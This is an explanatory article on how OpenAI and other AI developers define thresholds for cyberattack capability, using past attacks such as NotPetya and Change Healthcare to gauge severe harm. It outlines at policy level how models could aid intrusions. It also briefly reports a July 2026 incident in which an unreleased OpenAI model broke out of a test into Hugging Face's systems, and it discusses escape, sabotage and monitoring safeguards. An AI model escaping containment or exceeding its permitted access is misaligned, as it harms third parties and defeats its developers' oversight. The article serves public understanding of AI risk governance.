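# AI Models Capable of Cyberattack: When They Amplify Known Harms and When They Open New Ones

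## What makes a cyberattack severe, and what can an AI model contribute to one?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter, disrupt or take control of a computer system without its owner's permission. AI models that write and repair software can also help people attack it, because both tasks start with reading code closely and finding its flaws. The companies that build the most capable models therefore test new ones for hacking ability and classify that ability by the harm it could cause. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, distinguishes ability that amplifies existing ways of causing severe harm from ability that opens unprecedented ones. In September 2026, it placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, in the second category for the first time.

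"Severe" harm here has the meaning given in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ordinary computer crime is constant and falls far below that threshold. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, a large American health company, told the US Senate that his company alone repels more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. Whether AI could turn some of this activity into severe harm depends on what has held attackers back so far.

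### Flaws, exploits and targets

A few terms recur throughout the subject.

- A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. Example: a website that shows one customer another customer's bills.
- An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability, such as a program that reliably makes that website hand over the bills.
- An exploit chain joins several exploits. One might give an attacker control of a phone's browser, and the next might lead from the browser to the rest of the phone.
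- A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. Example: a flaw in an office router that only its discoverer knows about.
- A known but unpatched flaw is one for which a repair (a patch) exists, but which the owner has not yet repaired. Example: a hospital computer still running last year's software.
- A hardened target is a system built and maintained with strong, layered defences. Example: a bank's payment system in which one stolen password opens nothing of value.

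Many intrusions need no software flaw. An attacker with a valid password can log in if the system requires nothing else.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Most intrusions follow roughly the same order. The attacker picks a target and learns about it, gets a first foothold, and then gains more privileges and reaches more machines. Along the way, the attacker has to find the systems that matter and avoid notice. The effect comes last, when the attacker copies, locks, or destroys data, or gives false commands to equipment.

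The attack on Change Healthcare ran through these stages in nine days. The company, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. By Witty's account, criminals used stolen login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. They then moved on to other systems and copied data. On 21 February they released ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, and Witty decided to pay the ransom.

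In December 2015, attackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power at more than 50 substations, according to the *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial systems. The report dates the start of the groundwork to deceptive emails sent in May 2014, about nineteen months earlier. *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the law firm Hunton's summary of an analysis by the North American grid regulator, describes about six months of undetected reconnaissance inside the utility's systems. On either timeline, learning how the grid's controls worked took the attackers the longest.

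Security analysts would call that slow part the bottleneck, the stage that limits how often anyone tries an attack or how often it succeeds. The bottleneck differs from one attack to another, which matters for judging AI because help with a stage that was already easy changes little.

### Who attacks, and what they have lacked

Criminal groups are organised to make money. *Hacked to Pieces*, a study of ransomware in American hospitals by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes a common business model in which some people write the malicious software and others pay to use it. Attackers typically get in through deceptive emails or known flaws in widely used programs. These groups have many people and reusable tools, but they have mostly lacked specialist knowledge of industrial equipment and a supply of zero-days. They have also had little reason to buy either while easier victims were available.

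States have the specialists, time and intelligence services for sophisticated attacks. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), by three US Federal Reserve economists in Liberty Street Economics, notes that state attackers use more sophisticated techniques than criminals, chiefly to obtain strategic information and only in extreme cases to disrupt. But even a state has a limited number of people who can do the hardest work. Nussbaum's review of *Sandworm*, by the journalist Andy Greenberg, describes how Greenberg follows a single hacking group, which many analysts link to Russian military intelligence, from the Ukrainian grid attacks of 2015 and 2016 to the costliest attack of 2017.

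Lone actors have had the motive for a severe attack but lacked nearly everything else it requires. One person may be brilliant at finding flaws but know nothing about power stations, or about moving through a large company's network unseen. Lone actors usually get around this by borrowing what others have developed, and states do the same. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA), and within three months hackers working for two other governments had used it in attacks that spread around the world.

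### What the largest attacks have cost

One of those attacks was NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had no real interest in payment. It entered firms through tampered copies of Ukraine's standard tax software and spread abroad through the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies. The Federal Reserve economists call it the most damaging cyberattack in history and cite an estimate of $10 billion in damage.

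*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight listed companies as direct victims of NotPetya. They reported costs of about $1.8 billion in total, of which the drug maker Merck bore the most, at $670 million. On a conservative estimate, their customers lost a further $7.3 billion because the firms they relied on had stopped working. Adding the customers' losses to the $10 billion gives about $17 billion, though this probably counts some losses twice. Even that total is less than a tenth of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions", which has to mean at least $200 billion.

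WannaCry came six weeks before NotPetya and used the same leaked exploit. It affected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to *WannaCry (2017)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, and several governments attributed it to North Korea. Its cost is much less certain. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) took its headline figure from the risk-modelling firm Cyence, while other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even for a single victim, the estimate depends on which losses are counted. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, valued the lost activity at infected English hospitals at £5.9 million. The British government's broad estimate, covered in ITPro's *WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, report estimates*, was about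 fifteen times higher, mostly because it included the cost of restoring computer systems.

The attack on Change Healthcare cost the company's owner $3.1 billion in 2024, Healthcare Dive reported. That figure excludes what doctors and pharmacies lost while they could not bill. The attack also exposed the data of about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to the final count in PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers' Data*. A loss of privacy on that scale is serious, but it counts under OpenAI's definition only if it leads to injury or economic damage.

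The other famous cases are known for their physical effects, and few dollar figures exist for them. Criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast according to UPI (2021), and normal operation took five days to resume. CHDS's *2021 Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack* puts the ransom at $4.4 million, but that doesn't measure the wider cost. The attackers never reached the systems that move the fuel. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, which caused the shortages. The 2015 attack in Ukraine left about 225,000 customers without power for several hours. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is attributed by most analysts to the United States and Israel. It used several zero-days to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, perhaps a thousand of them by outside estimates. It proved that software could wreck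 guarded industrial machinery, but the harm in money and lives was far below the bar.

Deaths from ransomware are harder to count than financial losses, because death certificates don't list ransomware as a cause. The best evidence comes from American hospitals. *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) compared patients at attacked hospitals with patients elsewhere. According to its abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among people already admitted when an attack began. An earlier draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, or at neighbouring hospitals that took in diverted patients. Estimates from the same research programme, reported by SecureWorld (2024), put the total from 2016 to 2021 at 42 to 67 deaths among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance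 scheme mainly for older people. The true number across all patients must be higher, but this estimate already covers dozens of attacks over six years, and it would have to be many times too low for the total to reach the thousands. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in emergency department deaths from the WannaCry attack, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm.

So none of these attacks came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The economists' description of NotPetya as the worst attack dates from 2021, but an attack twenty times as costly since then would hardly have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's definition has no rule for adding attacks together, though. Ransom payments alone passed $1 billion in 2023, by a count that Witty cited, and the related losses are larger. A decade of cybercrime worldwide might meet the definition in total, even if no single attack does.

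The insurance market Lloyd's, working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, modelled a cyberattack that disables a major financial payments system. *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) puts the loss at $3.5 trillion of world output over five years, averaged over three levels of severity. In Lloyd's' *Counting the economic cost*, the mildest version costs $2.3 trillion and has a probability of about 1 in 30 years, while the worst costs $16 trillion and has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Even the mildest is more than ten times OpenAI's bar and 230 times the estimate for NotPetya.

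Those probabilities deserve caution because Lloyd's is a market for insurance against such events and acknowledges, as The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* pointed out, that attacks of this kind "have never been seen". But their absence so far does not refute the estimate, since an event with a 1-in-30 chance each year has about a 36% chance of not happening in thirty years.

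### Why larger harm has been rare

Scarce skill only partly explains what makes a cyberattack severe. Stuxnet and the grid attacks did need rare experts and long preparation. But NotPetya and WannaCry, which cost far more, relied on a leaked exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. None of the NHS organisations that WannaCry affected had followed official advice to install the patch. Developing the exploit took scarce skill, but once it leaked, people without that skill could use it. AI could likewise make expert work available to many more people.

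Attackers also struggle to get the effect they want. NotPetya spread well beyond its target, and Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed to infected Russian computers. WannaCry stopped spreading on its first day, when a researcher activated a kill switch in its code. Large systems are also less uniform than they look from outside. Lloyd's calls its own scenario extreme because firms in the payments industry mostly run their own software with few common components, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to bring down the whole industry.

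Recovery probably does more than anything else to keep losses down, though I would not expect it to feature much in discussions of hacking skill.

 

The economic damage from a cyberattack builds up over time, so an attack that costs hundreds of billions has to hit a great many organisations at once or stop them from rebuilding. In past attacks, some victims recovered within weeks. Crosignani and colleagues report that after NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and kept the fall in its volume to 20% by working manually. Ukrainian grid operators restored power within hours by switching to manual control. Patient numbers at attacked American hospitals returned to normal within about three weeks.

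The evidence for deterrence is weaker, because nobody can observe the attacks that fear of punishment prevented. Eight months after NotPetya, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia and, in Fortune's words, "vaguely threatened retaliation". American authorities recovered most of Colonial's ransom within about a month. Either response might make an attacker hesitate, but both came too late to limit the damage. Nothing done in response to the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine prevented NotPetya.

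Motive may matter more. Criminals need victims who can pay, and a mass-casualty attack would provoke a manhunt without earning them more money. States usually want to steal secrets or put pressure on a particular enemy, and they depend on the same banks and shipping lines as everyone else. Some people want to kill thousands of strangers, but they have rarely had the skills or staff to do it with computers.

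### What a model can contribute

An AI model most directly affects the skill and labour an attack requires. It can help in four main ways, and which attackers would benefit depends on the kind of help.

The simplest contribution an AI model can make to a cyberattack is explanation. It can teach a beginner what an error message means, summarise the manual for an unfamiliar industrial controller, or write a convincing email in a language the attacker does not speak. Lone actors and small groups gain most from this. Much of this information was already in textbooks and forums, so the model mostly saves them time and patience. A person who understands an attack may still be unable to carry it out.

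Finding software flaws takes expertise, and the number of experts has limited how much software anyone examines. A model can read far more code than a human team. Defenders can use the same ability to fix their own systems, and a discovered flaw causes no harm until someone builds a way to exploit it.

Turning a flaw into an exploit that works reliably has often taken a specialist days or weeks, and a hardened target may require a chain of exploits. If a model does this work, groups that never had zero-day exploits can get them. Known flaws also become more dangerous, because owners have less time to install a patch before a working exploit exists.

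The last kind is running many steps unattended. The model acts as an agent that operates software tools, reads the results, decides what to try next and carries on through the stages of an intrusion with little or no human direction. OpenAI's lower capability level for cybersecurity includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and its upper level includes finding and building zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Unattended operation affects the number of attacks as well as their quality. The Ukrainian grid attack occupied skilled people for months, which limited how many other targets they could work on, whereas an operator can run as many copies of a model as the available computing power allows. This lets a criminal group attack more victims with the same staff, and it could let a lone actor work without any staff.

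## What do "amplified" and "unprecedented" mean in OpenAI's rules?

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. It introduced the distinction between amplified and unprecedented harm in version 2, but attached it to a definition of the most dangerous hacking ability carried over from the beta with small changes. This is probably why the distinction and the definition do not quite match.

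### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models on a single scale of concern, as low, medium, high or critical, in each of four areas, including cybersecurity. A "low" model could help an attacker only with minor tasks such as translation. A "medium" model made skilled operators faster at the main tasks of an attack, and OpenAI's suggested threshold was saving them more than half their time. A "high" model could build demonstration exploits against hardened targets by itself, or carry out a whole operation given a detailed plan. A "critical" model could build working zero-day exploits across all software projects, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

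Nobody can test a model against all software, so OpenAI could hardly have confirmed that a model had reached the critical level for cyber. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the beta in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the critical thresholds were too high given how large a mistake could be. Version 2 lowered the critical cyber threshold from all software to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

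OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the levels had helped people think about how capable different models were. The change also removed the only figure in the cyber definitions for how much a model strengthens an attacker, the twofold saving of time, and version 2 does not replace it.

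The meaning of a level changed too. Under the beta, OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and used the second score to decide whether it could release the model or develop it further. In version 2, a level describes what the model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI judges the safeguards separately, so even strong safeguards don't lower a Critical model's level.

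### "Existing risk vectors" and "no ready precedent"

In version 2, OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical capabilities carry a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". "Vector" is security jargon for a route of attack. OpenAI's announcement from the same day, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says more simply that High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways".

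The announcement's term, "unprecedented", is stronger than the definition's "no ready precedent". "Unprecedented" means that nothing of the kind has happened before. A pathway could probably have "no ready precedent" even if a distant or partial example existed, as long as defenders had no close example to work from. The announcement also leaves out "qualitatively", the one word in the definition that requires a difference in kind.

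Neither text specifies what there must be a precedent for. OpenAI must mean that the type of attack is familiar, even if nobody has yet used it to cause severe harm. Ransomware against hospitals is an existing pathway in this sense. If a pathway had to have already caused severe harm to count as existing, cybersecurity would have no existing pathways, since no known cyberattack has caused harm that severe, and no cyber capability could qualify as High.

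The cyber definitions are more specific. Each level has two criteria, one for building exploits and one for running operations, and a model reaches the level by meeting either.

| Level and ability | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High, exploits | Builds demonstration exploits for high-value flaws in hardened targets, without human help | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities |
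| High, operations | Carries out a whole operation when given a detailed strategy | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical, exploits | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects, without human help | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical, operations | Invents and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a goal | Unchanged |

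### What counts as High

Version 2's definition of High begins with a general condition, that the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and then introduces the two abilities in the table with the words "including by". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, calls this threshold vague and objects that it requires "automating", since an AI model might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. Read literally, "including" also allows for models that remove a bottleneck in some other way, which answers the objection about automating. But both of OpenAI's examples are about automation, so its staff may well look for that.

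Because "or" joins the two examples, quite different models can qualify. One might automate exploit development but be useless inside a company's network. Another might never find a new flaw, yet run whole intrusions with stolen passwords and known weaknesses. Its inability to find new flaws would not make it less worrying, since the attack on Change Healthcare began with a stolen login.

OpenAI doesn't define "operationally relevant", but the phrase most naturally describes a flaw that would be useful in a real attack, including a zero-day. A model that finds and exploits a few zero-days by itself can therefore be High without being Critical.

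OpenAI associates its High level with a larger volume of existing cyberattacks, which might upset the balance between attack and defence. This is the clearest statement of what amplification means in cybersecurity, although OpenAI doesn't specify how much larger the volume has to be. The company has applied the level cautiously. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

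### What counts as Critical

The exploit clause of the Critical definition depends on several words that OpenAI leaves open.

- **"Many"** has no number attached, and no success rate or budget either. A model that breaks into 12 of 15 systems and one that breaks into 12 of 300 have both broken into the same number.
- **"Hardened"** differs from the High level's "reasonably hardened" by one adverb. The latest version of a popular browser is hard to break, and the same browser two years out of date is much easier.
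- **"Critical systems"** could mean infrastructure such as power and payments, or software on which a great deal else depends, such as operating systems. OpenAI's explanation mentions military and industrial systems and the company's own infrastructure. That points to places where a break-in would be dangerous, but it is not a definition.
- **"Without human intervention"** can't exclude people altogether, because somebody has to supply the tools and start the run. It is unclear whether a person may also choose the targets, restart a stuck attempt or check the result.

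OpenAI has since explained the threshold more loosely. *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". A model could meet that description even if a person guided some of the steps and the systems weren't critical. The looser wording is probably a simplification for general readers. Four weeks before the overview, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated the formal definition unchanged.

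The operations clause is clearer about the role of people, who supply a high-level goal and leave the rest to the model. It is less clear about what counts as "novel". OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". It mentions that a new zero-day or a new method of command and control (the channel through which attackers send orders to machines they have taken over) could make an operation novel. But every zero-day is new by definition, so if one is enough to make a strategy novel, Stuxnet-style attacks qualify and the bar is fairly low. If the plan of attack itself has to be new, the bar is much higher.

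The exploit clause doesn't mention novel methods. Expert teams have built zero-day exploits for hardened systems for many years, and a Critical model would do the same work in many systems without the experts. OpenAI says this could allow "catastrophe from unilateral actors", meaning that one person or group could cause it alone. On this account, the risk is new because of who can act, even though the method may be old.

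The framework's rules on biology support this reading. Under those rules, a model can be Critical if it can carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention, even if authorities already know and regulate the threat. So OpenAI seems to treat complete automation by itself as a new pathway. One could equally call it extreme amplification, and the framework contains no test for telling the two apart.

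### The five criteria and the 2021 baseline

Before setting any thresholds, OpenAI decides which kinds of ability to track. It tracks those that create risks meeting five criteria.

1. Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
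4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools and resources such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The fourth criterion introduces a second notion of novelty. OpenAI considers the scale of an outcome, the actor behind it and its cost when deciding whether it is net new. Suppose a criminal gang could attack twenty hospitals a year with the tools of 2021, and a model lets the same gang attack two thousand in a week. Each attack uses ordinary ransomware, so the pathway already exists and the harm is amplified. The outcome is still net new, because the gang could not have reached this scale without the model.

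Under OpenAI's rules, an amplified harm can still be "net new", because that term describes the outcome, while "no ready precedent" describes the route, and a known route can lead to a new outcome. The five criteria apply to an area such as cybersecurity, and one qualifying risk in the area may be enough, so it is possible that only the Critical harms are net new. But a model that removes a bottleneck to severe harm almost always makes some outcome larger, cheaper or available to more people, so harms under the High threshold would usually be net new too.

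The criterion gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year, and OpenAI doesn't explain the choice. That year precedes the wide public use of models like ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. A fixed date is useful because a baseline that moved forward each year would include help from the previous year's models, making each new model look like a small step.

The High threshold for biology repeats the 2021 baseline, but the cyber thresholds contain no date. They refer to "existing" bottlenecks, and by 2026 an attacker's existing tools could include several generations of AI models. OpenAI doesn't say whether a bottleneck still counts if an older model has already removed it.

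The fifth criterion fits cybersecurity poorly in another way. At the High level, OpenAI expects harm from a greater volume of attacks, whose combined losses might become severe over several years without being instantaneous or irremediable. A simultaneous wave of attacks, as in the hospital example, would fit the criterion better, but the High definition does not require one.

### What each level requires

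OpenAI has to protect a High model against theft while developing it. Before releasing the model to the public, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse, which can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what people do with it, and restricting some abilities to trusted users. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model acting harmfully by itself.

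The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, judges whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough against misuse.

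The same critique treats cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least while the developer controls the model, because small-scale misuse would probably come first, people would notice, and the developer could withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for amplified harm, which is mostly more attacks of a familiar kind. It is weaker for a new pathway, where the first misuse might be large-scale, and it fails once anyone can download and run the model.

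OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because the harm could come before release. A model that can break into well-defended systems might do damage if someone stole it or if it got out of its test environment.

Version 2 also tells OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written that standard, although its general duty to have sufficient safeguards continues. An appendix describes the High standard in detail, but Version 2 has nothing comparable for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

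Before the update, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had explained on 18 August that the company had tightened its security requirements and paused a significant number of training and testing jobs that fell short of them, while some work on Astra continued. Whether this partial halt satisfied the rule depends on whether requirements set out in blog posts count as a specified Critical standard. On a strict reading they do not, because they lack the detail of the appendix for High.

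The 2023 beta included a hypothetical case very close to this one. In it, staff forecast that a model will become critical in cybersecurity within six months, and training stops until safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "high".

### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI allows itself to change its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

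The case for the clause is that safeguards slow down defenders and researchers who have good reasons to use the model, and prevent less harm when attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. But the minimum it sets is relative. A company that only has to be more careful than its least careful competitor may end up with quite weak safeguards. The requirement not to raise overall risk is the better protection, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that requirement is met.

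A rival's release would also affect what counts as new. If criminals repeatedly used another company's model to attack by a new route, that route would then have a precedent. But the clause covers only safeguards, and OpenAI has no similar rule for moving an ability from Critical down to High when the harm becomes familiar. The cyber definitions depend on what a model can do, so a model that met the Critical definition would presumably stay Critical.

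### The same definitions in a legal document

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and European Union requirements. The company said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework divides cyber offence into three tiers. Tier 1 covers help with known methods. Tier 2 reuses the High definition and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word.

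These tiers do not use the phrase "no ready precedent". OpenAI's Tier 2 examples include both "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and a larger volume of existing attacks. Its Tier 3 examples mostly involve the model acting independently, such as directing its own campaigns or running long operations without human intervention. This fits the exploit clause of the Critical definition, where it matters more that no people are involved than that the method is new.

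The legal threshold for harm is far lower. The law covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. NotPetya's estimated $10 billion would be ten times that amount if all of it counted as property damage or losses. Cyberattacks therefore probably have precedents for serious harm under the law, though they have none under the Preparedness Framework.

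OpenAI also writes in this document that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. A model's level can therefore mean that OpenAI has demonstrated an ability, or only that it could not rule one out.

### Has OpenAI revised the distinction?

In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and said it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. The title refers to a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement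 learning (training by trial and reward). The company was still working on a framework to codify its practices. Version 2 appears to remain in force, since OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November.

The closest thing to a successor is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It organises safeguards by the model's stage: research, internal use or public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. After release, it puts more weight on the model's own behaviour, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigating users afterwards. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

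OpenAI still uses the High and Critical labels, but their requirements are now more similar. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring during reinforcement learning and during tests with tools for every model "of Sol capability or higher". GPT-5.6 Sol is a High model, and version 2 did not require such monitoring during the training of High models. In August, Astra's Critical status added one requirement, which was to monitor the model whenever anyone ran it with tools, including outside training and testing. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI was monitoring all research use of its frontier models and all internal use of them with tools.

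## Where do other developers set their cyber thresholds?

Most large AI developers have published rules like OpenAI's. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such rules in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve sets of them in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member firm's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them are hard to set and test.

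The companies agree on little beyond that. Some define their threshold by a skill the model must have, some by a harm, and some by help to a particular kind of attacker. Anthropic, whose Claude models are among the strongest at hacking, has no cyber threshold in its main safety policy.

### Anthropic's policy never had a cyber threshold

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined a threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, that required the company to add particular safeguards once a model reached it. Anthropic set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for automating AI research.

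Anthropic kept a separate list of abilities that needed more investigation, and cyber operations was the only item on it. The concern was that a model could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, writing complex malware, or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts and run tests, either before or after release, but did not tie any safeguards to the results.

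Anthropic gave two reasons. It did not yet know where a cyber threshold should lie, and it thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same skills. For weapons it had taken the opposite view and saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The contrast is reasonable, since a software company can often fix a flaw for all its customers with one update, and nothing comparable exists for a new pathogen. But the argument supports a high threshold better than no threshold, because defenders benefit only if they find the flaw and install the fix before an attacker exploits it.

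The company meant to settle the question in a later version. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- working with so much trust and access that a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) could carry out disastrous sabotage;
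- automating research, above all AI research.

None of Anthropic's thresholds covers hacking. Its list of policy changes goes back to the first version in 2023 and shows no cyber threshold being added or removed, so there has apparently never been one.

The rewrite also made thresholds less binding, so a cyber threshold added now would commit Anthropic to less than one written in 2025 would have. Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It had also concluded that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do and what the whole industry ought to do, but Anthropic does not promise to meet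 the industry standard alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model. But it defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automating AI research, so no level of hacking skill could trigger the promise. The company says it may also pause for other reasons.

### Is cyber harm too small to count?

Anthropic sets a higher bar for the size of harm than OpenAI does, which is one explanation for the gap. It uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that cost $200 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the world economy would probably absorb it.

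Zvi Mowshowitz considers this explanation in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August assessment. He understands the argument that cyber risk is "insufficiently catastrophic on its own", but finds the omission odd and thinks Anthropic has to deal with the risk in practice.

Anthropic's advice to governments supports his objection. In June 2026 the company proposed that regulators be given the power to block dangerous AI releases. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four catastrophic risks, which include large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities. A month later, Anthropic updated its own policy and left cyber out again. It is hard to see why the risk is catastrophic enough to include in a law but not in the company's own thresholds.

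Part of the answer is that Anthropic covers cyber offence in a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's AI safety law and similar rules. Anthropic says the framework sorts models into tiers of capability for each of its risks. So the company does grade hacking ability where it has a legal duty to manage the risk. The gap is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as its view of what best practice should be.

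Anthropic could have based a cyber threshold on its rules on weapons, which separate known weapons from new ones much as OpenAI separates existing pathways from unprecedented ones. A model reaches the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of world-leading specialists, of whom Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds. The weapons must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while the example year in OpenAI's rules is 2021. A cyber version of the threshold might be a model that can replace the few people who build exploit chains against hardened targets.

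### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the level for cyber uplift if it could help enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost, or the resources they need, at least tenfold. The September 2025 version dropped the tenfold figure and instead asked whether the model gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

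The tenfold test measured amplification directly, and testers could at least try to estimate it. But making an attack ten times cheaper changes little if it is already cheap and criminals hold back for other reasons. The later wording avoids that problem, though whoever applies it has to guess how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google wants tighter protection against theft, along with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. Managers must approve the safety case before general release. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level so that it has some warning before a model gets there.

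Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from harmful outcomes and lists three for cybersecurity. The first is an automated break-in, from start to finish, at a company-sized network that follows best security practice. The second is automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. The third is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which need not involve a software flaw.

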